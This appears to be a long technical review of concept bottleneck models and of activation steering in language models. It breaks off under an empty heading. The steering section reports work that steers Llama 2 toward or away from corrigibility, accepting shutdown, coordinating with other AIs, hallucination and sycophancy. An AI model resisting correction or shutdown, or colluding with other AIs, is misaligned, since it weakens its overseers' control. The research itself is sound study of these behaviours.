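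The audit also found that rounding the full-photograph model's concept scores to "yes" or "no" left species accuracy at 72.6 percent. Hard concepts therefore don't prevent leakage here, because the full list of majority-vote labels is nearly enough to identify the species. Adding joint training to the model with 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90 to 71 percent, as the cat-and-dog example predicts.

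A score that depends on only a small patch of the photograph may still depend on the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked where in the photograph each score of the 33-pixel model peaked. The peak lay near the correct part 80 percent of the time for concepts about the head or beak, but only 18 percent of the time for concepts about the body. The scores for bodies, wings and tails were often based on the head, which is the most distinctive part of many birds. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the figure for bodies to 46 percent, but the figure for tails stayed below 10 percent.

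Finally, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, this lowered the concept's score by 0.44 on average, far more than blurring a random area did. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by only 0.03, yet the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases. The two drops can't be compared directly, because the scales differ and a probability close to 1 may barely change even when the evidence for it weakens. Still, the scores would have given a user little idea why the predicted species had changed.

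This also makes corrections harder to trust. If a birdwatcher looks at a tail and corrects the model's prediction of its colour, she changes a number that the model may have computed from the head. The audit did not test corrections directly, so it does not show how often such corrections lead to a wrong answer.

### Adding the missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training loss. The concept loss falls when the concept can be read from its score, whether or not the score also contains other information. A component assigned to "black wing" could encode the entire photograph and still have a perfect concept loss, as long as the wing colour was readable from it. Minimising the task loss then favours keeping any other information that helps the model name the species.

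To fix this, they add a third loss, which penalises a score for containing anything that the concept's label does not predict. For yes-or-no concepts, this loss amounts to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The cat's scores of 0.96 and 0.94 correspond to about 3.2 and 2.8 on the unbounded scale that networks convert into probabilities, so the noise would mostly hide the difference between them. Users can also enter the fixed targets as corrections, whereas Koh and colleagues had to take percentiles of the training scores.

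To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues hid some of the labelled attributes from the model. They then trained one classifier to guess a hidden attribute from the concept labels alone, and another to guess it from the labels and the model's scores. The second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about the attribute, measures how much information the scores contain beyond their concepts. Such estimates depend on how good the classifiers are. Nobody knows the true amount of leakage on real photographs, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests a measure on synthetic data in which the researchers could set the amount.

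Almudévar and colleagues tried three values of γ, the weight on the new loss. On the bird benchmark, with about half of the attribute groups hidden, a standard bottleneck was 77.6 percent accurate. The modified model reached 78.3 percent with a low γ, 77.4 with a medium one and 73.5 with a high one. The high setting lowered accuracy by about 4 points and reduced the measured leakage from 3.8 to 2.4 percent. Both leakage figures have standard deviations of about 1, so the reduction is uncertain.

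On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the high setting lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and reduced leakage only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent. Concept embedding models leaked 27.2 percent on the same data, more than a network with no concepts. The remedy removed all measurable leakage only on computer-generated scenes. But the answer in those scenes was an object's shape, which the concepts reveal little about, and accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 30.

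Almudévar and colleagues do not see the lower accuracy as a defect, because it reflects less use of information outside the concepts. In their tests, low and medium settings also gave the best results when the researchers corrected some but not all of the concepts, whereas correcting many concepts in a standard bottleneck could increase its error. On the bird benchmark, a low setting did not lower accuracy, but it left most of the leakage in place, at 3.4 percent.

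### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model must either get the missing information elsewhere or make mistakes. If users will not accept the mistakes, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes to be the normal case, some leakage is necessary, and the aim should be to control where it goes.

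Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the model's internal representation of each concept splits into a part C̄, which a correction changes, and a remainder R, which it leaves alone. The first condition is sufficiency, which means that the remainders contain everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The bar means "given that one already knows C". The second condition is localisation:

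I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here i is one concept and −i stands for all the others. The part that a correction changes should contain as much information about the answer as the true label would, and that information should not also appear elsewhere. Otherwise, the model could use the copy instead of the corrected part.

To train for sufficiency, one sets every concept to its true label, has the model predict the answer and adds the resulting task loss to the objective. This teaches the second part of the model to use corrected concepts together with the remainders. Localisation is too hard to optimise directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it tends to follow, because using the corrected value is simpler for a network than learning to store the concept a second time.

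A test on birds used only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, was 47.6 percent accurate. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units, trained with the added loss, was 73.3 percent accurate and predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did. Its accuracy also rose when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concept predictions, whereas corrections hardly changed the accuracy of a model with the same extra units but no added loss.

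For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky model to the five with the largest weights in the independent one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and the leaky model without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the well-trained leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as a model that most researchers would call interpretable.

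We learn little about the 500 other units from this comparison. Each may have a small weight, but together they must account for most of the 26-point gain, and no user can see what they contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list also gives only a partial explanation, and is much less accurate. The 22 scores in a strict bottleneck do describe the bird only partially, but they completely determine the model's answer, so the user can see exactly why it made a mistake, which they can't do with the leaky model.

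The dispute is therefore partly about what a concept model is for. Benign leakage may be acceptable if the model is meant to let people improve an accurate prediction by adding what they know, but not if people need to check the whole basis for a decision. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

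### Correct corrections that make the answer worse

The defence depends on corrections continuing to work, but the two conditions do not guarantee this. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed the gap in October 2026 in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and however small the shortfall in sufficiency. The proof uses artificial cases, so it does not show that such harm is common.

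The harm arises because a correction changes the concept score but not the side channel. For example, a model might often miss black wings in backlit photographs. If its side channel records the backlighting, the model can learn to treat "not black, but backlit" as a black wing. When a person corrects the score to "black", the model receives "black" with backlighting, a combination that may have been rare in training, and can make a wrong prediction. Training with every concept set to its true label includes that combination, but only with all the other concepts correct too. In practice, people check only a few concepts.

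To see how often this happens, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from the bird dataset and trained models with a side channel on each. They then corrected the concepts to their true labels one at a time, in 512 random orders. In models without any added loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss, correcting all 50 lowered the task loss slightly, but 91.2 percent of the orders still passed through at least one point where the model did worse than with no corrections.

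The 91.2 percent figure counts any increase, however slight, and the increases were usually small. At the worst point in an order, the loss was 0.0054 higher on average, about a quarter of the harm full correction had done in the original models. The harm was greater when the concept list left more of the task unexplained, which is also when a side channel is most useful.

Verghese and colleagues added a second loss to reduce the harm. During training, they corrected a random set of concepts, then corrected one more, and penalised the model if its task loss went up. They kept this penalty from altering the concept scores, so the model had to change how it used them. With both added losses, the average harm at the worst point fell to 0.0004, and the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 percent.

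Accuracy without corrections was almost the same in all three versions, at 77.9 percent with neither loss, 78.2 with the first and 78.1 with both. Adding the losses did not reduce task accuracy, although the concept predictions became slightly worse than in the original models. Comparing the three versions by accuracy alone would not have shown which of them responded badly to a true correction.

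## Concept bottlenecks with machine-written concepts

From 2022, researchers used language models instead of people to write the concepts, and image-text models to score each image against them. This extended concept bottlenecks to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. But it also made it harder to tell whether a score measures the concept it is named after.

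### From prompt to prediction

The image-text model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and the dot product of the two tends to be high when the text fits the image. A photo of a badger should therefore score higher for "black-and-white striped fur" than one of a hammer, even though nobody has labelled either photo for fur.

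Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a system called LaBo on this idea. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote 500 sentences about each class. The researchers split these into short phrases and removed the class names, which would have given away the answer. They kept 50 phrases per class, favouring those that CLIP matched to only a few classes and that together covered many aspects of the class. A linear layer learned how much each phrase counts towards each class.

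The LaBo paper compares LaBo with a black-box model, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. On ImageNet, LaBo was 83.97 percent accurate and the black-box model 83.90 percent. Across eleven datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7 percent and the black-box model 87.4 percent. LaBo trailed by the most, 4.4 points, on a set of textures. With only one training image per class, LaBo led by 63.4 percent to 51.7 percent, because GPT-3 had supplied knowledge that the black-box model had to learn from images.

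In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to image networks other than CLIP. They asked GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They filtered out long phrases, near-copies of class names or of other concepts, and concepts that matched no training images well. They then trained a linear layer on the image network's features so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for one concept. The final layer has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so that a person can read them.

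| Dataset | Concepts | Black-box model (percent) | Black-box model with a sparse final layer (percent) | Label-free bottleneck (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

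The bottleneck is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the ordinary black-box model. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it is about as accurate as the sparse black-box model, and conclude that the concepts themselves do not lower accuracy. But this comparison favours the bottleneck, because each of its concept scores combines all the network's features. Its 30 weights can therefore use every feature, while those in the sparse black-box model can use only 30.

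LaBo's 12-point lead over the label-free model on ImageNet comes mostly from a stronger image network. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares both designs on the same small CLIP network, where LaBo reached 72.1 percent, the label-free model 67.5 and a linear classifier 72.6. The paper's own bottleneck reached 74.0 percent and beat the linear classifier on all eleven datasets tested. Some of this advantage may come from its concept labels, which the researchers produced with a second CLIP network. The labels also depend on the image's correct class, since a concept counts as present only if it belongs to that class, much as in the majority-vote labels for birds.

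### Why nonsense concepts can work

Some of LaBo's results suggest that the wording of the concepts matters little once there is plenty of training data. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's phrases with text from Wikipedia or the dictionary database WordNet, ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. They also showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept. Averaged over all the datasets, people judged that the concept applied to only 14 percent of these images, though the low resolution of some photographs made the task harder.

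For label-free models, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* traces this insensitivity to what it calls the linearity problem. Let f(x) be the image network's features, W_c the table of weights that turns them into concept scores, and W_f the weights of the final layer. The model then computes

answer = W_f × (W_c × f(x)) = (W_f × W_c) × f(x)

The two tables multiply into one, so the model is just a linear classifier on the network's features. Suppose there are two features, a and b, and the best possible score for "cat" is 3a − b. Take two meaningless concepts, "yeoxs" with the score a + b, and "hboxpfschan" with the score a − b. Final weights of 1 and 2 give

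(a + b) + 2 × (a − b) = 3a − b

which is the best score for "cat". The model loses no accuracy, and explains the cat as one part yeoxs and two parts hboxpfschan.

Concepts can replace the features in this way whenever there are at least as many independent concept scores as features. The 4,505 ImageNet concepts outnumber the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the image network they were used with. Limiting the number of final weights restricts the model somewhat, but apparently not enough to make the concepts matter.

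To test this, the researchers trained linear bottlenecks on 100 ImageNet categories, using either random strings of letters or words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law as the concepts. The models were still more than 85 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for a linear bottleneck with relevant concepts. The accuracy of a linear bottleneck is therefore no evidence that its scores match their names. A linear score for "striped fur" may still be meaningful, since linear probes can detect many concepts well.

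### A non-linear layer and a black-box teacher

To keep the whole model from reducing to a single table of weights, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* predicts the concepts with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

Even so, the model with random strings classified more than half of the photographs correctly, compared with 1 percent for guessing. One likely reason is that an image-text model assigns a vector to any string, even "yeoxs", so the score still varies with what the image shows. Another is that no ReLU separates the concept scores from the final layer, so the final weights still merge with the layer just before them and the answer depends on the outputs of the earlier ReLU. Those outputs were trained to predict the concept scores,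 so a poor concept set leaves less useful information in them. The choice of concepts now affects accuracy, but the answer need not depend on what the concepts mean.

The non-linear step also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0 to 82.3 percent. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the researchers used distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities as well as the correct labels. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70 percent chance of showing a wolf and a 25 percent chance of showing a husky, the student learns that the two look alike, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone. The teacher was a black-box linear classifier on the same image features.

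Distillation raised accuracy to 85.5 percent, 5.8 points below the teacher's 91.3. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, it raised accuracy from 33.6 to 35.4 percent, while the teacher reached 47.3. Distillation trains only the final layer, so it cannot add information to the concept scores, but it could teach that layer to use information already hidden in them. The researchers say that distilled models still need testing for leakage.

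The gap depends heavily on which image-text model supplies the concept scores for training. The figures above are for SAIL. With SigLIP, the same image network reached 90.1 percent, 1.2 points below the teacher, and a stronger image network narrowed the gap to 0.4 points. But the researchers tested random strings only with SAIL, so it is unclear how much the more accurate versions depend on relevant concepts.

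They also propose a way to check a concept set before training. For each image, they turn the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and measure their entropy, or how evenly they are spread. A low value means a few concepts stand out. With SAIL, the relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.66 on the ImageNet categories, while the Roman-law terms had 4.50, close to the maximum of 4.61. With CLIP, the two sets had almost the same entropy, and on the bird photographs the Roman-law terms had slightly lower entropy than the real bird attributes. The check therefore seems unreliable for CLIP, the model that most of these bottlenecks use.

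### Keeping every prediction with CBM-zero

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) uses the algebra behind the linearity problem to turn a trained black-box model into a concept model, CBM-zero, without changing any of its predictions. An invertible map converts the model's activations to concept scores, so the activations can be reconstructed exactly from the scores.

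The toy example contains such a map. If a = 2 and b = 1, the scores for yeoxs and hboxpfschan are 3 and 1. Half their sum is a, and half their difference is b. The score for "cat" is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, which equals 3a − b. The conversion discards no information, so it cannot lower accuracy.

Wang and colleagues report that CBM-zero is more accurate than other concept bottleneck models and explains its predictions comparably well. But the unchanged predictions do not show that the explanations are informative. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) recommends testing an explanation by using it to predict the model's output and measuring the error. CBM-zero's error on this test is zero by design, and so is the error for the explanation that uses yeoxs and hboxpfschan. Checking whether the scores match the concepts' names requires comparing them with labels that people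 have given to images.

Even with well-chosen names, a user would learn less from CBM-zero than from a strict bottleneck without leakage, because an invertible map carries everything in the activation into the scores, including information the concept list doesn't name. If the black-box model recognises cows partly by the grass behind them and "grass" is not on the list, the grass still affects the answer through the scores of other concepts. The advantage of CBM-zero is that it describes a model someone may already be using, whereas a strict bottleneck replaces that model.

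With a linear map like the one in the toy example, correcting a concept score is the same as adding a steering vector to the activation, and it can have the same unintended effects on other properties. For example, raising the yeoxs score by 2 while holding the other score fixed adds (1, 1) to the activation.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) used human-labelled data, including the bird photographs with all 312 attributes, to test whether scores measure the concepts they are named after. CLIP could barely detect the bird attributes, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57 (guessing gives 0.5), while predictors trained on the human labels reached 0.86 to 0.88. Yet bottlenecks built on CLIP's scores classified the species about as accurately as those built on the trained predictors.

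Panousis and Marcos therefore propose a metric, also called Clarity, that combines three quantities. Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, precision (P) is the share of active concepts that the annotators had marked as present, and accuracy (A) is the share of images the model classifies correctly. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is a harmonic mean, which is dominated by its smallest value, so high accuracy makes up for wrong concepts less than it would in an ordinary average. A label-free bottleneck using the bird attributes had an accuracy of 0.70, a sparsity of 0.96 and a precision of 0.17. The ordinary average of these is 0.61, but the model's Clarity was 0.35. Panousis and Marcos argue that such a model fails as an interpretable model because its explanations are short but mostly wrong.

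The label-free model activated about 12 of the 312 attributes for each photograph, and about two of those 12 were correct. In two photographs that Panousis and Marcos examine closely, the annotators had marked 28 and 30 attributes, so attributes picked at random for those photographs would be correct 9 to 10 percent of the time.

Two of their own models had similar accuracy but very different precision. The one built on CLIP was 76.4 percent accurate, with a precision of 0.18 and a Clarity score of 0.38. The one trained on human labels was 77.5 percent accurate, with a precision of 0.54 and a Clarity score of 0.72. The most accurate of the models they selected for high Clarity also used CLIP. It named 83.2 percent of the birds correctly, but its precision was only 0.15.

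As Panousis and Marcos acknowledge, these comparisons put label-free models at a disadvantage because they were designed for much larger concept lists. A predictor trained on the crowdworkers' noisy labels can also learn to reproduce their mistakes. Clarity depends little on the number of active concepts, because with 312 attributes, sparsity is 0.84 when 51 are active and 0.98 when 6 are.

They also showed 50 people the active concepts for a series of images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision alone and −0.47 with its accuracy. These correlations seem to rest on only eight models, so Clarity's small advantage over precision means little. The correlations also show which explanations people trusted, not whether that trust helped them spot mistakes.

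### How many concepts a task needs

Adding concepts usually raises accuracy, but by less and less. LaBo's average accuracy over eleven datasets was 79.0 percent with one phrase per class, 83.8 percent with five and 85.7 percent with fifty. Even five phrases per class means 5,000 phrases for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, more than a person could realistically check.

Researchers at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan instead limited each prediction to at most five concepts, partly to reduce leakage. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes how they extract the concepts from a black-box model's own features. Their model was more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but the lead author, Antonio De Santis, says black-box models still outperform it.

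*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the number of concepts to the task. For images, it starts with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 8,192 features and a black-box teacher. In each round, it finds the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Of the features active in those parts, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the bottleneck recognise chainsaws.

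| Task | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 distinct categories) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs (10 breeds) | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines (20 categories) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines (15 types) | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers (102 species) | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions (7 types) | 447 | −2.2 |

The accuracy figures give every class equal weight, and the two gains of 0.3 points are no larger than the variation between training runs. On two text-classification tasks, bottlenecks with about 100 concepts came within 0.2 points of a trained teacher. The choice of concepts also matters. When Stammer and colleagues picked features at random in the image tasks, the bottlenecks used 231 concepts on average and fell 2.1 points short of the teacher. With the full method, they used 145 concepts on average and fell 0.4 points short.

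During final training, the system repeatedly cuts the concept list at a random point, so the bottleneck learns to work with only the first few concepts. On Imagenette, the dogs, and the mixed animals and machines, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90 percent of the bottleneck's full accuracy. The skin lesions needed 135 concepts to reach that level, and more than twice as many to reach 98 percent. The number of concepts needed can also vary between images. One photograph of a gorilla took two concepts to pass 90 percent confidence, while one of a polar bear took 14 to reach 95 percent.

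Part of this compactness comes from letting each concept vary in strength. When Stammer and colleagues allowed only "present" or "absent" on Imagenette, the bottleneck needed 90 concepts instead of 34 to reach about the same accuracy. The skin-lesion result also depended on adapting the dictionary to the task. With the original dictionary, the bottleneck was 12.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Retraining the dictionary to preserve the teacher's predictions reduced the gap to 2.2 points.

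The system first selects the concepts, and an automated agent then names them, for example by editing images to test whether a feature responds to colour or shape. The system selects features that bring the bottleneck closer to the teacher, so the bottleneck can copy any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review the names before anyone uses such a model for important decisions, and argue that a few dozen are manageable. However, the skin-lesion model, where an undetected shortcut could do the most harm, has 447 concepts to review.

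## Contrastive steering vectors in Llama 2

In a concept model such as CBM-zero, correcting a concept score amounts to adding a vector to the network's activation. With language models, researchers usually skip the concept model and add the vector directly. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced a widely used way to do this, contrastive activation addition (CAA), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They tested it on the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Those models are now far behind the best ones, but later researchers have used the same method, and often the same models, to study when steering works and what it makes worse.

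### Computing and adding the vector

An earlier method, activation addition, used the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts and worked inconsistently. CAA averages this difference over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For example, one question for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected or changed by people) is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the two prompts end with the letters for "yes" and "no".

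The two prompts differ in a single token, so the difference between their activations at that token should mostly reflect the choice. For a set D of questions p, each with a matching letter c⁺ and an opposite letter c⁻, the steering vector at layer L is

v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a_L(p, c⁺) − a_L(p, c⁻)]

where a_L is the activation at the answer letter. While the model writes a reply, the researchers add α × v at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. The steering strength α can be negative, which pushes the model away from the behaviour.

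Suppose each activation has two numbers and there are two questions. In the first question, A is the corrigible answer. The activation is (3, 4) after A and (1, 2) after B, so the difference is (2, 2). In the second question, B is the corrigible answer. The activation is (1, 5) after B and (3, 3) after A, so the difference is (−2, 2). The average of the two differences is v = (0, 2). The first number in each activation depends only on which letter came last, so its differences cancel when each letter is the corrigible answer once.

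If a token in a new reply has the activation (4, 1), steering at strength 1 changes it to (4, 3), and steering at strength 4 changes it to (4, 9). If the second number rarely exceeds 5 in ordinary text, the later layers were not trained to handle a 9, and their output may no longer make sense.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the activations for refusing and complying answers separated visibly at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

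### Seven behaviours and a small loss on MMLU

Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector for each of seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 questions per vector. They scaled the vectors to the same length and tested them on 50 new questions per behaviour. The table gives their results for the larger model. The behaviour scores are the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The MMLU scores are the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.63 without steering.

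| Behaviour | Score at −1 | Score unsteered | Score at +1 | MMLU at −1 | MMLU at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
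| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven behaviour scores, and adding it raised all of them except sycophancy. The "survival instinct" score has a misleading name because, judging by the paper's prompts and example replies, a high score means the model accepts being switched off.

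The vectors also added to the effect of written instructions encouraging a behaviour, for five of the seven behaviours. Telling the model to be corrigible raised its score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. For immediate rewards, the score was 0.66 with the vector alone, 0.81 with the instruction alone, and 0.94 with both.

The effects were different when the smaller model answered open questions and GPT-4 rated its replies from 0 to 10. Adding the vector for immediate rewards raised the rating from 1.65 to 4.38, and the sycophancy vector now worked as intended, raising the rating from 0.58 to 1.26. But the rating for refusal stayed at about 4.6 whether the researchers added the vector, subtracted it or left it out.

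Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering does not significantly affect MMLU scores. The score fell by an average of only 1.4 points across the fourteen steered versions. However, they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The largest fall, from 0.63 to 0.57, came from subtracting the hallucination vector, one of the more obvious uses for steering, and removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. The test had 570 questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the differences, but subtraction lowered the score for six of the seven vectors.

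Larger strengths made the model's writing worse, as both GPT-4 and human readers noticed, so the researchers kept the strengths small.

### Why the effect and the damage both depend on strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out what happens as α grows in a simplified language model. For each token z, they compute a number M(z), which measures how much more likely the token is after texts that show the concept than after texts that don't. Steering then changes the probability of z from p(z) to a value proportional to

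p(z) × e^(α × M(z))

Imagine a vector for joy and a sentence that could continue with "table", "nice" or "happy". Each unit of strength multiplies the weight of "nice" by 10 and the weight of "happy" by 100, and leaves "table" unchanged. Rescaling the weights to add up to 100 percent gives these probabilities:

| Strength | "table" (percent) | "nice" (percent) | "happy" (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
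| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it. For example, "nice" suits the concept, but its probability rises only until "happy" takes over. The total probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve. At high strengths, only a few words remain likely, which helps explain why strongly steered text becomes repetitive.

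To measure the damage, they use cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next in ordinary text. For small strengths,

increase in loss ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of M(z) over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because the unsteered model already predicts its training text as well as it can, so a tiny step in either direction costs almost nothing. The effect on the concept, by contrast, starts out proportional to α. Reducing the strength from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter.

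Very large strengths cause a different problem. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so only the proportions between the numbers matter. At strength 100, the activation (4, 1) from the earlier example becomes (4, 201), which points in almost the same direction as the steering vector, (0, 2). Any other activation of ordinary size would end up pointing that way too, so in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt.

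The theory assumes that each text involves a single concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Neither assumption holds in practice, but experiments on eleven language models still showed the rise and fall in individual tokens' probabilities. The loss was lowest near zero strength and increased in both directions. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, with some exceptions where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text broke down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

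### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the toy example, steering at strength 4 turns the activation (4, 1) towards the steering vector and increases the activation's length from 4.1 to 9.8. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two changes in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes worked about as well when every activation was scaled to the same length, but probes given only the length did little better than chance. The information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely in the activation's direction.

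Although this result seems to favour methods that rotate the activation and keep its length fixed, such methods can weaken the other information in the activation. For example, rotating (4, 1) to the same angle as (4, 9) without lengthening it gives (1.7, 3.8). The first number, which stands for all the other information, shrinks from 4 to 1.7. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that strong steering at a fixed length similarly leaves less room for other information in real models.

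Their experiments are consistent with this. Strong rotation greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia passages. Making the rotated activations 20 percent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the steered concept changed by at most about 2.5 points. Ordinary addition already lengthens strongly steered activations, and it often preserved MMLU accuracy better than rotation to the same angle.

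The increase in activation length does not fully explain the results, though. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token at the same strength and then shrank the activations back to their original lengths, the results hardly changed. They steered at only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through.

Adding a vector moves activations in a straight line, which may not suit concepts that lie along a curve, such as the circle of weekdays. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next and produced outputs that looked more like the model's normal ones. But Gupta and colleagues had seen abrupt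 jumps between days when moving around the circle in an early layer, so the benefit may depend on the model or the layer.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can raise the average score even when it lowers the score on many questions. If it raises the score by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on 40 others, the average still rises by 0.8. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect of CAA on each question separately. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

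For each question, they varied the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred the matching answer to the opposite one. The slope of the best-fit line through these values is the question's steerability, which varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so adding the vector in those cases pushed the model away from the intended behaviour.

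The format of the answers explained part of the variation. In some datasets, the vector worked better when the matching answer was A, and in others when it was B, with similar differences between "yes" and "no". The researchers had balanced the letters in the training pairs, as in the toy example. This removes the letter from the average difference, but it does not ensure that the model responds equally to the vector whichever letter is the matching answer. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

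Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77), even though the models differ in size, design and training data. Vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They transferred worse between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

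### Predicting which vectors will work

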